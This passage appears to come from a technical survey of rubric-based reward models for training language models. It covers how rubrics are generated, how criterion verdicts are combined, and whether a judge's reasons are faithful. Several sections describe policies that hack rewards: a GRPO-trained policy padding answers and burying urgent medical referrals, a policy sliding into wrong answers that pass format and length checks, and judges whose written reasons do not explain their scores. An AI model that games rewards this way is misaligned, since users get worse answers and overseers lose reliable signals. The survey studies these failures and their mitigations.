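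Anugraha and colleagues also retrained the model with parts of the data missing:

| Training data | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 83.5 |
| Without the short explanations | 83.1 |
| Without the rubrics | 76.3 |
| Without the reasoning traces | 71.2 |

The rubrics and the reasoning matter a lot for accuracy, but the short explanation, the part a busy user would read, adds almost nothing. The researchers say they kept it to make the output more interpretable.

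The evidence that R3 can follow any rubric is weaker than the evidence that it is accurate. Every test example came with a rubric or prompt that was absent from training, so results on new rubrics can't be compared with results on familiar ones. On FeedbackBench, which tests grading against custom rubrics, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's rank correlation with the reference scores from 0.67 to 0.72. Prometheus, an older and smaller rubric-based judge, reached 0.79, perhaps because its training data resembled the benchmark. On yes-or-no checks of whether summaries were faithful, training made all three Qwen3 models worse, and the smallest fell from 75.9% to 66.7%. None of these tests changes the rubric while holding the answer fixed, so they don't measure how well a developer could steer the score by changing the rubric.

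### RM-R1: reward for the right verdict

RM-R1 writes its own rubric and is trained in two stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues gave pairs of answers to a stronger model, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked it to write structured reasoning that justified the labelled preference. They then trained RM-R1 to imitate about 8,700 of these traces. The traces don't quite match RM-R1's task, because the stronger model was told which answer was preferred and RM-R1 has to work that out.

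The second stage is reinforcement learning, with the reward model itself in the role of the policy. It judges pairs from a cleaned version of an 80,000-pair preference dataset, plus 8,000 pairs on code and 10,000 on maths. GRPO then maximises the average reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward for a judgment $j$ is

$$R(x,j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

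The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judgment with a correct verdict earns 1 whether its rubric is sensible or absurd.

The prompt also tells the model to sort each task into "chat" or "reasoning". For chat it writes a rubric. For maths, code and other problems with a correct answer, it solves the problem first and compares both answers with its own solution. Chen and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model:

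| Version | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Original model with a prompt | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 89.5 |
| Plus instructions to write a rubric or solution | 90.1 |
| Plus sorting tasks into two types | 90.8 |
| Plus imitation of worked judgments first (RM-R1) | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning on verdicts accounts for most of the improvement, while the instructions to write a rubric or solution account for 0.6 points. Small gains are expected on RewardBench because top scores are already close to the maximum, but these results don't suggest that the rubric is the main source of RM-R1's accuracy.

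Reasoning in general helps. Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1's base model on the same preference data to output only the verdict. That version averaged 77.4 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, while RM-R1 averaged 81.2, with nearly all of the gain on RM-Bench and RMB.

The best RM-R1 model averages 81.5, compared with 78.8 for the best single-score model tested, which has 70 billion parameters, and 74.2 for ArmoRM. But size matters a great deal. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models average 73.9 and 69.2, no better than ArmoRM, which is about as large and doesn't have to generate a written evaluation before each score.

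### DeepSeek-GRM: pooling many judgments

A reward model that writes text can give a different judgment of the same answer each time it runs, whereas a single-score model always gives that answer the same number. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation in a model called DeepSeek-GRM. The model reads a prompt with one or more answers and writes "principles", or criteria for that particular case. It then critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10.

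An early experiment showed why the model needed training to write good principles. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles before judging, its accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions went from 76.1% to 75.9%. When it used only the principles that had led to correct scores, its accuracy was 77.8%. That figure is inflated because the filter used the same labels as the test, but the experiment suggests that principles help only when they are good.

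Training starts with judgments sampled from existing language models. Liu, Wang and colleagues rejected samples with wrong results and dropped cases as too easy if every sample was right. For hard cases they sometimes revealed the best answer in the prompt, but knowing the answer led the model to take shortcuts in some of its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage uses GRPO. With several answers, the reward is 1 if the labelled best answer gets strictly the highest score and −1 otherwise. With one answer, the score has to equal the label to earn a reward of 1.

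When in use, DeepSeek-GRM judges the same case $k$ times, with the answers in shuffled order, and adds up the scores:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is answer $i$'s score in sample $j$. Two good answers may both get 8 in a single judgment. Over 32 judgments their totals can reach 320, so a small but consistent difference has room to show. A second reward model, the meta reward model, can also predict which of the judgments are correct, so that only the most promising half count.

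| Model, all built on Gemma 2 27B | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Single-score model | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM without principles, one judgment | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments and the meta reward model | 72.8 |

One written judgment is therefore only slightly better than a single-score model with compatible training data, and clearly worse on questions with verifiable answers (59.8 against 66.7). Pooling judgments brings larger gains, but it takes more computation and makes the score harder to interpret. Each of the 32 judgments may use different principles, so no single rubric explains the total. The meta reward model returns only a number, so nobody can tell why it discarded half of the judgments.

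### Where the rubrics come from

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists three sources of criteria: people, another model, or the reward model itself. Domain experts write the rubrics for benchmarks such as HealthBench, which tests medical answers, but their time is too expensive for training sets with tens of thousands of prompts. Asking a language model to write the rubrics is cheaper.

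In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a judge loses when it writes its own rubrics instead of using human-written ones. They used RubricBench, a set of answer pairs chosen so that surface features often point to the wrong answer. The open model GPT-OSS-120B picked the better answer 59.0% of the time with its own rubrics and 83.1% with rubrics written by people. GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, did little better, scoring 60.3% with its own rubrics and 61.1% with none. The smallest RM-R1 scored 46.0%, which is below chance but less bad than it sounds, because the benchmark selects for misleading pairs.

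Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective. A model given only a prompt tends to write general criteria, such as clarity and completeness, that most answers satisfy about equally. Distinguishing between two close answers requires a more specific criterion, such as whether a necessary safety warning is present. One remedy is to compare answers that people preferred with answers they rejected, and to write down the differences.

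### OpenRubrics: rubrics from contrasts

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built a large dataset of prompts and rubrics from preference pairs in general chat, instruction following, science and medicine. For each prompt, a language model saw the answers in order of preference and wrote criteria that would explain the order. Some criteria are hard rules, which state explicit requirements of the prompt, and others are principles, which describe general qualities such as sound reasoning.

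The next step filters out rubrics that lead to wrong verdicts. The same language model judges each pair again with the rubric in its prompt. A rubric survives if these verdicts match the preference labels on at least half of the pairs for that prompt, and only the correctly judged pairs stay in the dataset. If a prompt has just two answers, there is only one pair, and the model has to judge it correctly. The filter can't detect useless rubrics, because a vague one also passes if the model would have picked the right answer without it.

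The labels for science and medicine are also somewhat suspect, because language models wrote the answers and two single-score reward models ranked them. The rubrics in those fields therefore reflect how two opaque models rank answers, rather than what scientists or doctors prefer.

Liu, Xu and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and the other to compare two answers using that rubric. Together they form Rubric-RM, which first writes a rubric and then compares the answers. Because the rubric depends only on the prompt, a developer can store it and reuse it for every answer to the same prompt.

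In one test case, the task was to write a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two older judges chose the longer, more colourful answer, which broke the limit. Rubric-RM listed the limit as a hard rule in its rubric and chose the answer that met it.

Across ten test sets, Rubric-RM averaged 70.1%, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier reasoning reward model of similar size. The reported 8.4% gain is in percentage points. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 57.7% when prompted to write rubrics and judge with them, so the training matters. Taking the majority of five judgments raised Rubric-RM's score to 73.0%.

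Rubric-RM leads the same 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 by about 10 to 20 points on four tests of instruction following, but by less than 2 points on RM-Bench's chat questions and on HelpSteer3, a set of general preferences. This pattern makes sense because a hard rule, such as a paragraph limit, is easy to write down and check. The results give less reason to expect that generated rubrics capture subtler qualities.

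Policies also improved, but by less. DPO on Rubric-RM's preferences raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 77.3 to 79.5. Using ArmoRM's preferences instead lowered the score from 77.3 to 76.0.

### CDRRM: evidence before criteria

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that rubrics written in one step contain many redundant criteria. Most of the existing rubrics they examined had at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few at random and retrained the reward model, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. The same result would appear if the judge made little use of the rubric, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

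One method adds a step in which a large model profiles each of two answers on the qualities that matter for the prompt. The model must quote the relevant words from the prompt and the answer as evidence. It then writes a short rubric from the differences between the two profiles. As in OpenRubrics, the method keeps a rubric only if it leads to the labelled preference.

CDRRM averaged 85.8% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, using a rubric writer trained on 3,000 examples and Qwen3-8B, without further training, as the judge. The judge averaged 76.4% alone and 79.0% with a writer trained on one-step rubrics. The profiling step evidently produces more useful criteria.

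Comparing these results with Rubric-RM's is harder, because CDRRM's rubric writer sees both answers. In one example, the longer answer stops mid-sentence, and the first criterion is that an answer must not do this. The criterion is fair, but the rubric writer has already found the decisive flaw, and the judge only has to confirm it. Such a rubric helps to explain one comparison, but as a standard for all the answers a policy might write to the prompt, it may miss any flaw that neither of these two answers had.

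### Rubric-ARM: training the writer and the judge together

Rubric-RM trains its rubric writer and judge separately, so the writer gets no feedback on whether its rubrics help. Xu and colleagues add that feedback in Rubric-ARM. Both parts first learn to imitate existing rubrics and judgments, then take turns at reinforcement learning. The judge trains first, with the writer fixed, and receives a reward for matching the preference label. The writer then trains with the judge fixed, and receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the right verdict and 0 if not.

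The judge is trained first to reduce noise in the writer's reward, which depends on both the rubric and a judge that may err. When Xu and colleagues reversed the order, average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.4%. The judge also earns a format reward for giving an explanation for every criterion before its decision. Without this reward, average accuracy was 72.6%, and accuracy on a test of precise instructions fell from 41.9% to 25.6%. Going through every criterion seems to help the judge notice broken rules. But the format reward requires only that the explanations are present, not that the decision agrees with them.

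The full Rubric-ARM system scored 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM on the same tests. It was also faster than a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, taking 34 seconds for 100 prompts instead of 260. In online training with GRPO, rewards from Rubric-ARM raised a policy's average over several benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, while rewards from RM-R1 raised it to 52.3.

Rewarding a rubric writer for correct verdicts does not directly train it to describe the task well. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, tested this by adding such a reward to the rubric writer in their own system, ReVeR. Preference accuracy rose, but the rubrics agreed less well with those written by experts. This matters to anyone who plans to read the rubrics, because a criterion can help predict which answer was preferred without being something a knowledgeable person would ask for. A policy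 trained on the resulting scores may also learn to exploit that difference.

### Recovering principles from existing preferences

Contrasts can also produce one short list of principles for a whole dataset, so developers can see what they are about to train on. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) searches for the few written principles that best allow a language model to reproduce a set of preference labels. The list is called a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a method in which people write the principles first and a model uses them to give feedback.

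A language model proposes principles that could explain the label on each pair of answers, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one of the answers or marking the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm ranks the principles by the number of votes that match the labels minus the number that don't, drops those that are rarely relevant, and keeps the top few.

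To test whether the lists affect a judge's decisions, Findeis and colleagues reversed the human labels in a standard preference dataset, so that the worse answer counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution, and with 66% on new pairs when given a constitution derived from 65 pairs. Reversing all its normal judgments would have given 73%, so a short text produced most of the increase that a full reversal would have. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same constitutions, which shows that a rubric's effect depends on the judge model. On the original labels, constitutions gave no real improvement because GPT-4o already shared most of those preferences.

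Findeis and colleagues caution that different constitutions can reproduce the same labels about equally well, so a principle that predicts people's choices may not be the reason for them. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) pursues a similar goal without training a model. It extracts criteria from individual pairs and compresses them into a small core set that a developer can read and edit.

### Computing the score from written verdicts

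A reward model can keep written criteria and still compute its result. Sun and colleagues do this with a bank of criteria that they extracted from preference pairs. For each prompt, a small network selects six criteria, and a judge compares the two answers on each one. The overall result is

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the judge's result on criterion $i$, positive if it favours the first answer, $w_i$ is the criterion's learned weight and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to the prompt. This is close to ArmoRM's design, with written criteria in place of fixed dimensions. It scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as the human rubrics, although it lagged by 9 points on safety.

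Liu and Wang's ReVeR computes a score for a single answer. The rubric writer works from the prompt alone, and the judge gives 0 or 1 for each hard rule and 0 to 100 for each principle. The score is the number of hard rules met plus a fraction below 1 for the principles, so principles can never outweigh a hard rule. An answer that meets three of four hard rules and averages 80 on the principles scores 3.79, while one that meets all four but averages 10 scores 4.10. Liu and Wang report higher average accuracy from this 4-billion-parameter system than from pairwise rubric models twice its size, so computing the score need not reduce accuracy.

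This arithmetic ensures that the total follows from the verdicts, but the judge still generates each verdict as text. ReVeR's judge can run a short program to check criteria such as word limits and base its verdict on the output, but it has to rely on its own reading to judge vivid language. Its score for that principle may not follow from the explanation beside it, just as RM-R1's final choice may not follow from its rubric.

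## How are verdicts on criteria combined into a training reward?

After a judge gives a verdict on each criterion, a rule combines the verdicts into the single number that GRPO uses as a reward. Most systems use a weighted sum, where a small change in one weight can reverse which answer the policy learns to prefer.

### The weighted sum

A plain weighted average works when every criterion describes something desirable. Many rubrics also list faults, such as a false claim, and give them negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a formula that handles both:

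$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if not. An answer earns the weight of each desired criterion it meets and the absolute weight of each fault it avoids. Dividing by the sum of all absolute weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

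Suppose a patient asks how much of a painkiller to take. The rubric gives +5 for the correct dose, +3 for saying when to see a doctor, +2 for listing side effects and −5 for a false claim. The penalty is converted into 5 points for making no false claim, so the maximum is 15. Answer A meets all three desired criteria but contains a false claim, so it earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 points. Answer B gives only the correct dose and says nothing false, so it earns 5 + 5 = 10 points.

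| Treatment of a false claim | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of −4 | 10/14 | 9/14 | A |
| Weight of −5 | 10/15 | 10/15 | Tie |
| Weight of −6 | 10/16 | 11/16 | B |
| Weight of −5, plus a veto | 0 | 10/15 | B |

By choosing a weight of −5, the rubric's author has made a false claim count exactly as much as leaving out both the side effects and the advice on seeing a doctor, whether or not they thought of it that way. The two answers both score 10/15, and the optimiser receives only that score. A developer who keeps the verdicts on each criterion can see why the answers tied.

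*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes another common version, which subtracts the penalties, divides by the total weight of the desired criteria alone and clips the result to between 0 and 1. A then scores (10 − 5)/10 and B scores 5/10, so they still tie. For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale, and GRPO removes both when it normalises the scores within a group.

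The exception is the clipping, which raises negative totals to 0. An answer that lists the side effects but makes a false claim totals 2 − 5 = −3, and one that makes a false claim and gets nothing right totals −5, so both receive 0. The first formula would have given them 2/15 and 0, which would have trained the policy to favor the first answer slightly.

### Vetoes

A veto takes a criterion out of the bargaining. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdicts on a few chosen criteria:

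$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times \prod_{k \in \text{veto}} s_k$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the answer respects the constraint and 0 if it violates it. With a veto on false claims, A scores 0 and B keeps its 10/15. No quantity of extra advice can buy A's points back, and nobody has to decide whether the penalty should be 4 or 6.

This certainty has drawbacks. A wrong date and a tenfold overdose both bring the score to 0, so the policy gets no credit for making the less serious mistake. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer contains a false claim. Judge errors also do more damage. If the judge wrongly detects a false claim in B, B loses its whole reward instead of 5 points out of 15. Vetoes therefore suit faults that are serious and easy to detect. ReVeR's scoring rule is milder, because an answer that fails one hard rule keeps its credit for the others.

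### Why a weight may not have its stated effect

The weights in a rubric determine the reward only if the judge is equally good at every criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, as the judge's average score for answers that truly satisfy it, minus the average for answers that don't. On average, a criterion with weight $w_k$ influences the reward as if its weight were $w_k \Delta_k$. A judge that gives only 0 or 1 and makes no mistakes has a gain of 1 on every criterion. If the judge misses half of all false claims, its gain on that criterion falls to 0.5 and the −5 weight acts like −2.5. Answer A then beats B on average, although the rubric is unchanged.

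The problem is larger when verdicts are continuous. Fan and colleagues used the judge's log-probability of "Yes" minus its log-probability of "No" as the verdict. With the language model Mistral-7B as judge, gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore counted more than twice as much as a criterion one standard deviation below it, even with equal weights.

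Surprisingly, correcting this by rescaling every criterion to have the same gain reduced the share of groups of answers that the reward ranked entirely correctly, from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's noise. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced the share to 31.4%, because it produced many ties, which count as errors on this measure. The paper's own remedy limits how far any single criterion can separate two answers, and it ranked answers better than the other methods tested. The "correct" ranking orders answers by the number of criteria they meet, so the test doesn't measure whether the criteria were the right ones.

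### One overall rating instead of a sum

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and compare it with implicit aggregation, where the judge considers the whole rubric at once and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Such a judge might rate A well below B because a false claim about a medicine is dangerous, or it might rate A well above B. In either case, someone who saw only a rating of 6 couldn't tell which considerations had decided it.

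Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers, and had language models write a rubric from each answer. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The essential criteria in its rubric include applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. For explicit aggregation, they weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so a response earned points for avoiding them.

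They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. In the main baseline, the same judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

#### HealthBench and its grader

HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it covers seven themes, including emergency referrals and asking for missing context. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, most of them for a particular conversation. Thirty-four "consensus" criteria apply across many conversations.

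A language model, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, so the scores depend on the accuracy of its verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data for checking those verdicts, which consist of 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a consensus criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always returned "met" would match 77% of their judgments but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

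A score of 0.709 is better than it looks, because physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. In *MeditronFO* (2026), physicians scored 0.672 when compared with their colleagues on the same cases, and the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is less favourable to graders, which scored 0.667 to 0.674 while physicians scored 0.728, but it compared them on only 52 cases. Good graders are probably about as reliable as a single physician on these criteria. That is a modest standard, and the check doesn't cover the thousands of criteria written for individual conversations.

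Graders also differ in strictness. In *MeditronFO*, a new grader scored a model 6.4 points lower on HealthBench's consensus criteria than OpenAI's published result for the same model, so HealthBench scores from different graders aren't comparable.

#### Results

Implicit aggregation achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over the rating without a rubric. It also did better overall than explicit aggregation, whose fixed weights Gunjal and colleagues describe as easier to control but potentially brittle. However, GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% may come from the policy learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The 7% gain is more trustworthy because GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers.

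A second experiment helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Here, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on some HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Implicit, model-written rubric without a reference | 32.0 |
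| Implicit, physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Implicit, model-written rubric based on a reference | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced about two-thirds of the largest gain. Turning the reference into a rubric added another 4 points.

Removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. A weight can determine which of two answers scores higher, as it does for A and B, and still have little effect on a policy's average score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that removing the pitfalls may have made no difference because model-written pitfalls rarely describe the mistakes that policies make.

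### What the policy learns from each rule

Later work gives a stronger reason to worry about the weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts, varying how verdicts were combined but keeping the wording of every criterion the same. A separate judge then scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score is based on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. The appropriateness score is based on the consensus criteria, which were not used in training and cover, for instance, whether an emergency referral is clear.

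| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Under the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. This happened because an answer can miss the most important point and recover the marks with easier ones, just as answer A makes up for its false claim. When the researchers edited the untrained policy's answers, naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that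 the referral not be buried in text.

Grouping the criteria limits this trade, because a response gets no credit for meeting an easy criterion until it also meets the others in that group. ProRubric, which the same work proposes, builds on this idea. But neither grouping nor an overall rating restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. In science, where many criteria require a real derivation, an overall rating recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost.

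*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found a similar pattern, but which method scored higher depended on whether the benchmark adjusted for length. After 200 training steps, explicit aggregation scored 56.2 on HealthBench's hard subset and implicit aggregation scored 50.5. With the length adjustment, explicit aggregation scored 3.8 and implicit aggregation scored 31.9. Answers under explicit aggregation had grown to about twice the length of the others, possibly because an overall rating stops rising when further details no longer change the judge's opinion, whereas a sum rises with every additional criterion met.

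The same insensitivity has a drawback. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that a single verdict on the whole rubric dilutes each criterion. With ten equally weighted criteria, a difference in originality moves the overall comparison by only a tenth of its size, and differences in the other nine can easily hide it. An overall rating from 1 to 10 may not change at all. Separate verdicts would record the difference, so if the policy became less original, a developer could find out when.

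Some evidence suggests that aggregation matters less. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the verdicts fixed and tried several ways of weighting and grouping them. None consistently improved evaluation accuracy, and one of the few gains was 0.27 percentage points. But the test ranked existing answers, which were not produced by training on the rule being tested, so few of them would exploit its weaknesses.

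### When a sum of valid rewards goes wrong

The weighted sum can reinforce the wrong behaviour even if every part-score is accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, using dimensions instead of rubric criteria. They train a policy to solve maths problems, with separate rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length.

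They call the first step profile aliasing. With equal weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length has the profile [1, 0, 0], and a well-formatted wrong answer that is too long has [0, 1, 0]. Both total 1, so the optimiser receives the same reward for each. A wrong answer that passes on format and length has the profile [0, 1, 1] and totals 2, more than either.

The second step, shortcut lock-in, develops during training. Format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, so answers with the profile [0, 1, 1], which are wrong but earn the format and length rewards, soon become common. Once few groups contain a correct answer, GRPO has few correct answers to reinforce. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. Someone watching only the total would have thought training was going well, but plotting the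 three rewards separately would have shown the problem immediately.

The proposed remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. ArmoRM's gate varies them with the prompt, but AMRP varies them with the policy's progress:

$$w_i = K\,\frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}, \qquad U_i = S_i\,V_i\,P_i$$

$K$ is the number of rewards, so the weights average 1. $S_i$ is large when reward $i$ lags behind the others, $V_i$ when it fluctuates, and $P_i$ when it has stopped improving. Multiplying the three gives the most weight to a reward that has several of these problems at once. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the averages over three maths tests were:

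| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed, accuracy counts double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Doubling the relative weight of accuracy wasn't enough, probably because a correct answer that fails on the other two rewards only ties with a short, well-formatted, wrong one. AMRP restored accuracy but did worse on format and length. If all three rewards mattered equally, the fixed weights would have been better, averaging 75.4 against AMRP's 66.8. AMRP also doesn't account for accuracy being the main goal. It raised that weight because accuracy lagged, and it would do the same for a trivial reward that was hard to earn. Because the weights keep changing, a developer also needs to log them to know what the policy was learning at any given time.

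On questions that required citations, AMRP raised a Llama policy's correctness from 37.4 to 65.7. But it added less than one point when the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, because these tended to rise together anyway.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain why adjusting fixed weights is an unreliable solution. For example, a short guess might always earn a point for brevity, while a full attempt at a problem earns a point for correctness 60% of the time. With equal weights, the guess is worth 1 and the attempt 0.6 on average. Halving the weight of brevity makes the attempt the better choice, but on problems that the policy solves only 40% of the time, the guess is still worth more, at 0.5 against 0.4. In a simplified model with two rewards, they prove that GRPO ends up favouring the easier one under any rule that treats the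 two equally, even if the policy initially favours the harder one. In their experiments, lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

Their alternative is a gate that gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. A short wrong guess then earns nothing, while a short correct solution still earns more than a long correct one. To choose which reward controls the gate, they train briefly on each one alone and pick the one that changes the policy least, on the theory that easily exploited rewards cause large changes. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the gate solved 58% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22% when the rewards were added together. The gated policy's answers were also 44%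 shorter than those of a policy trained on correctness alone.

Mathematics suits this approach because a program can check the answer. On a medical rubric, the controlling verdict would come from a judge that may be wrong, and each wrong rejection would cancel the credit the answer earned on the other criteria.

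## Do the stated reasons explain the score?

Every rule for combining verdicts takes the verdicts as given. The judge usually writes reasons beside them, which a developer will read to learn why an answer lost marks. But the developer can't tell from reading the reasons whether they are faithful, that is, whether they produced the score.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. Some check whether a judge's scores on separate criteria predict its overall verdict, or whether its reasons match the ones people give. Others change the judge's input and check whether the verdict changes when a criterion is reversed, as it should, and stays the same when an irrelevant label is added.

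### Predicting the verdict from the criterion scores

If an overall verdict follows from the criterion scores, it should be predictable from them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto. In this benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. They asked four judges to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, to consider how much each criterion should count for that question, and then to give an overall verdict. The five criterion scores and the verdict all used the same five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better".

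They then fitted a regression for each judge:

$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

where $o$ is the overall verdict, $f_j$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight that fits best and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in verdicts that the better version accounts for. The rest is unexplained:

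| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

For the last of these, knowing all five criterion scores hardly helps to predict the verdict that the judge gives a few lines later.

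Some of the gap arises because the regression uses one set of weights for all questions, while the judges' instructions allowed them to weigh the criteria differently for each one. ArmoRM's gate also changes its weights with the prompt, so ArmoRM could fall short of 100% on this test even though its score is an exact sum of its parts.

Missing data may also contribute. The software recorded "no preference" when it couldn't find a score in the judge's text, which happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores in the runs without reasoning. Replacing real scores with ties weakens the link between the individual scores and the overall score. But this can't be the main cause everywhere. QwQ-32B left about 60% unexplained whether 5% of its scores were missing or fewer than 1%, and GPT-4o mini left a quarter unexplained even though its scores were almost never missing.

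High schematic adherence wouldn't prove faithfulness either. A judge could pick a winner first and then raise that answer's score on every criterion, and those scores would predict the verdict perfectly without having caused it. The same data give some reason to suspect this, because scores on different criteria were closely correlated, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. When scores are nearly interchangeable, regression can't identify which of them the verdict depended on. Conciseness was less correlated with the other criteria, but partly because the judges largely ignored it in the overall verdict.

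None of this is visible in the benchmark's final results. After the usual method converts verdicts into a ranking of models, the criterion scores explain 99.8% of the ranking. That is not very impressive, since a regression with five inputs can easily fit a list of about a dozen models. Reward model training uses verdicts on individual answers, so the figures in the table are more relevant. They come from a single benchmark and old judges, and newer judges may well do better.

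In a follow-up, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) treat the unexplained part as a bias and measure it as $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the explained share. An unexplained share of 26.2% gives a bias of 0.51. They found that this bias tends to be much larger than the effect of reformatting the answers. Their method pulls all scores towards a common centre and adds random noise, so that a bias of the measured size rarely moves the results by more than a chosen tolerance. This discourages people from reading much into small differences, but it doesn't make the judge's reasons more faithful.

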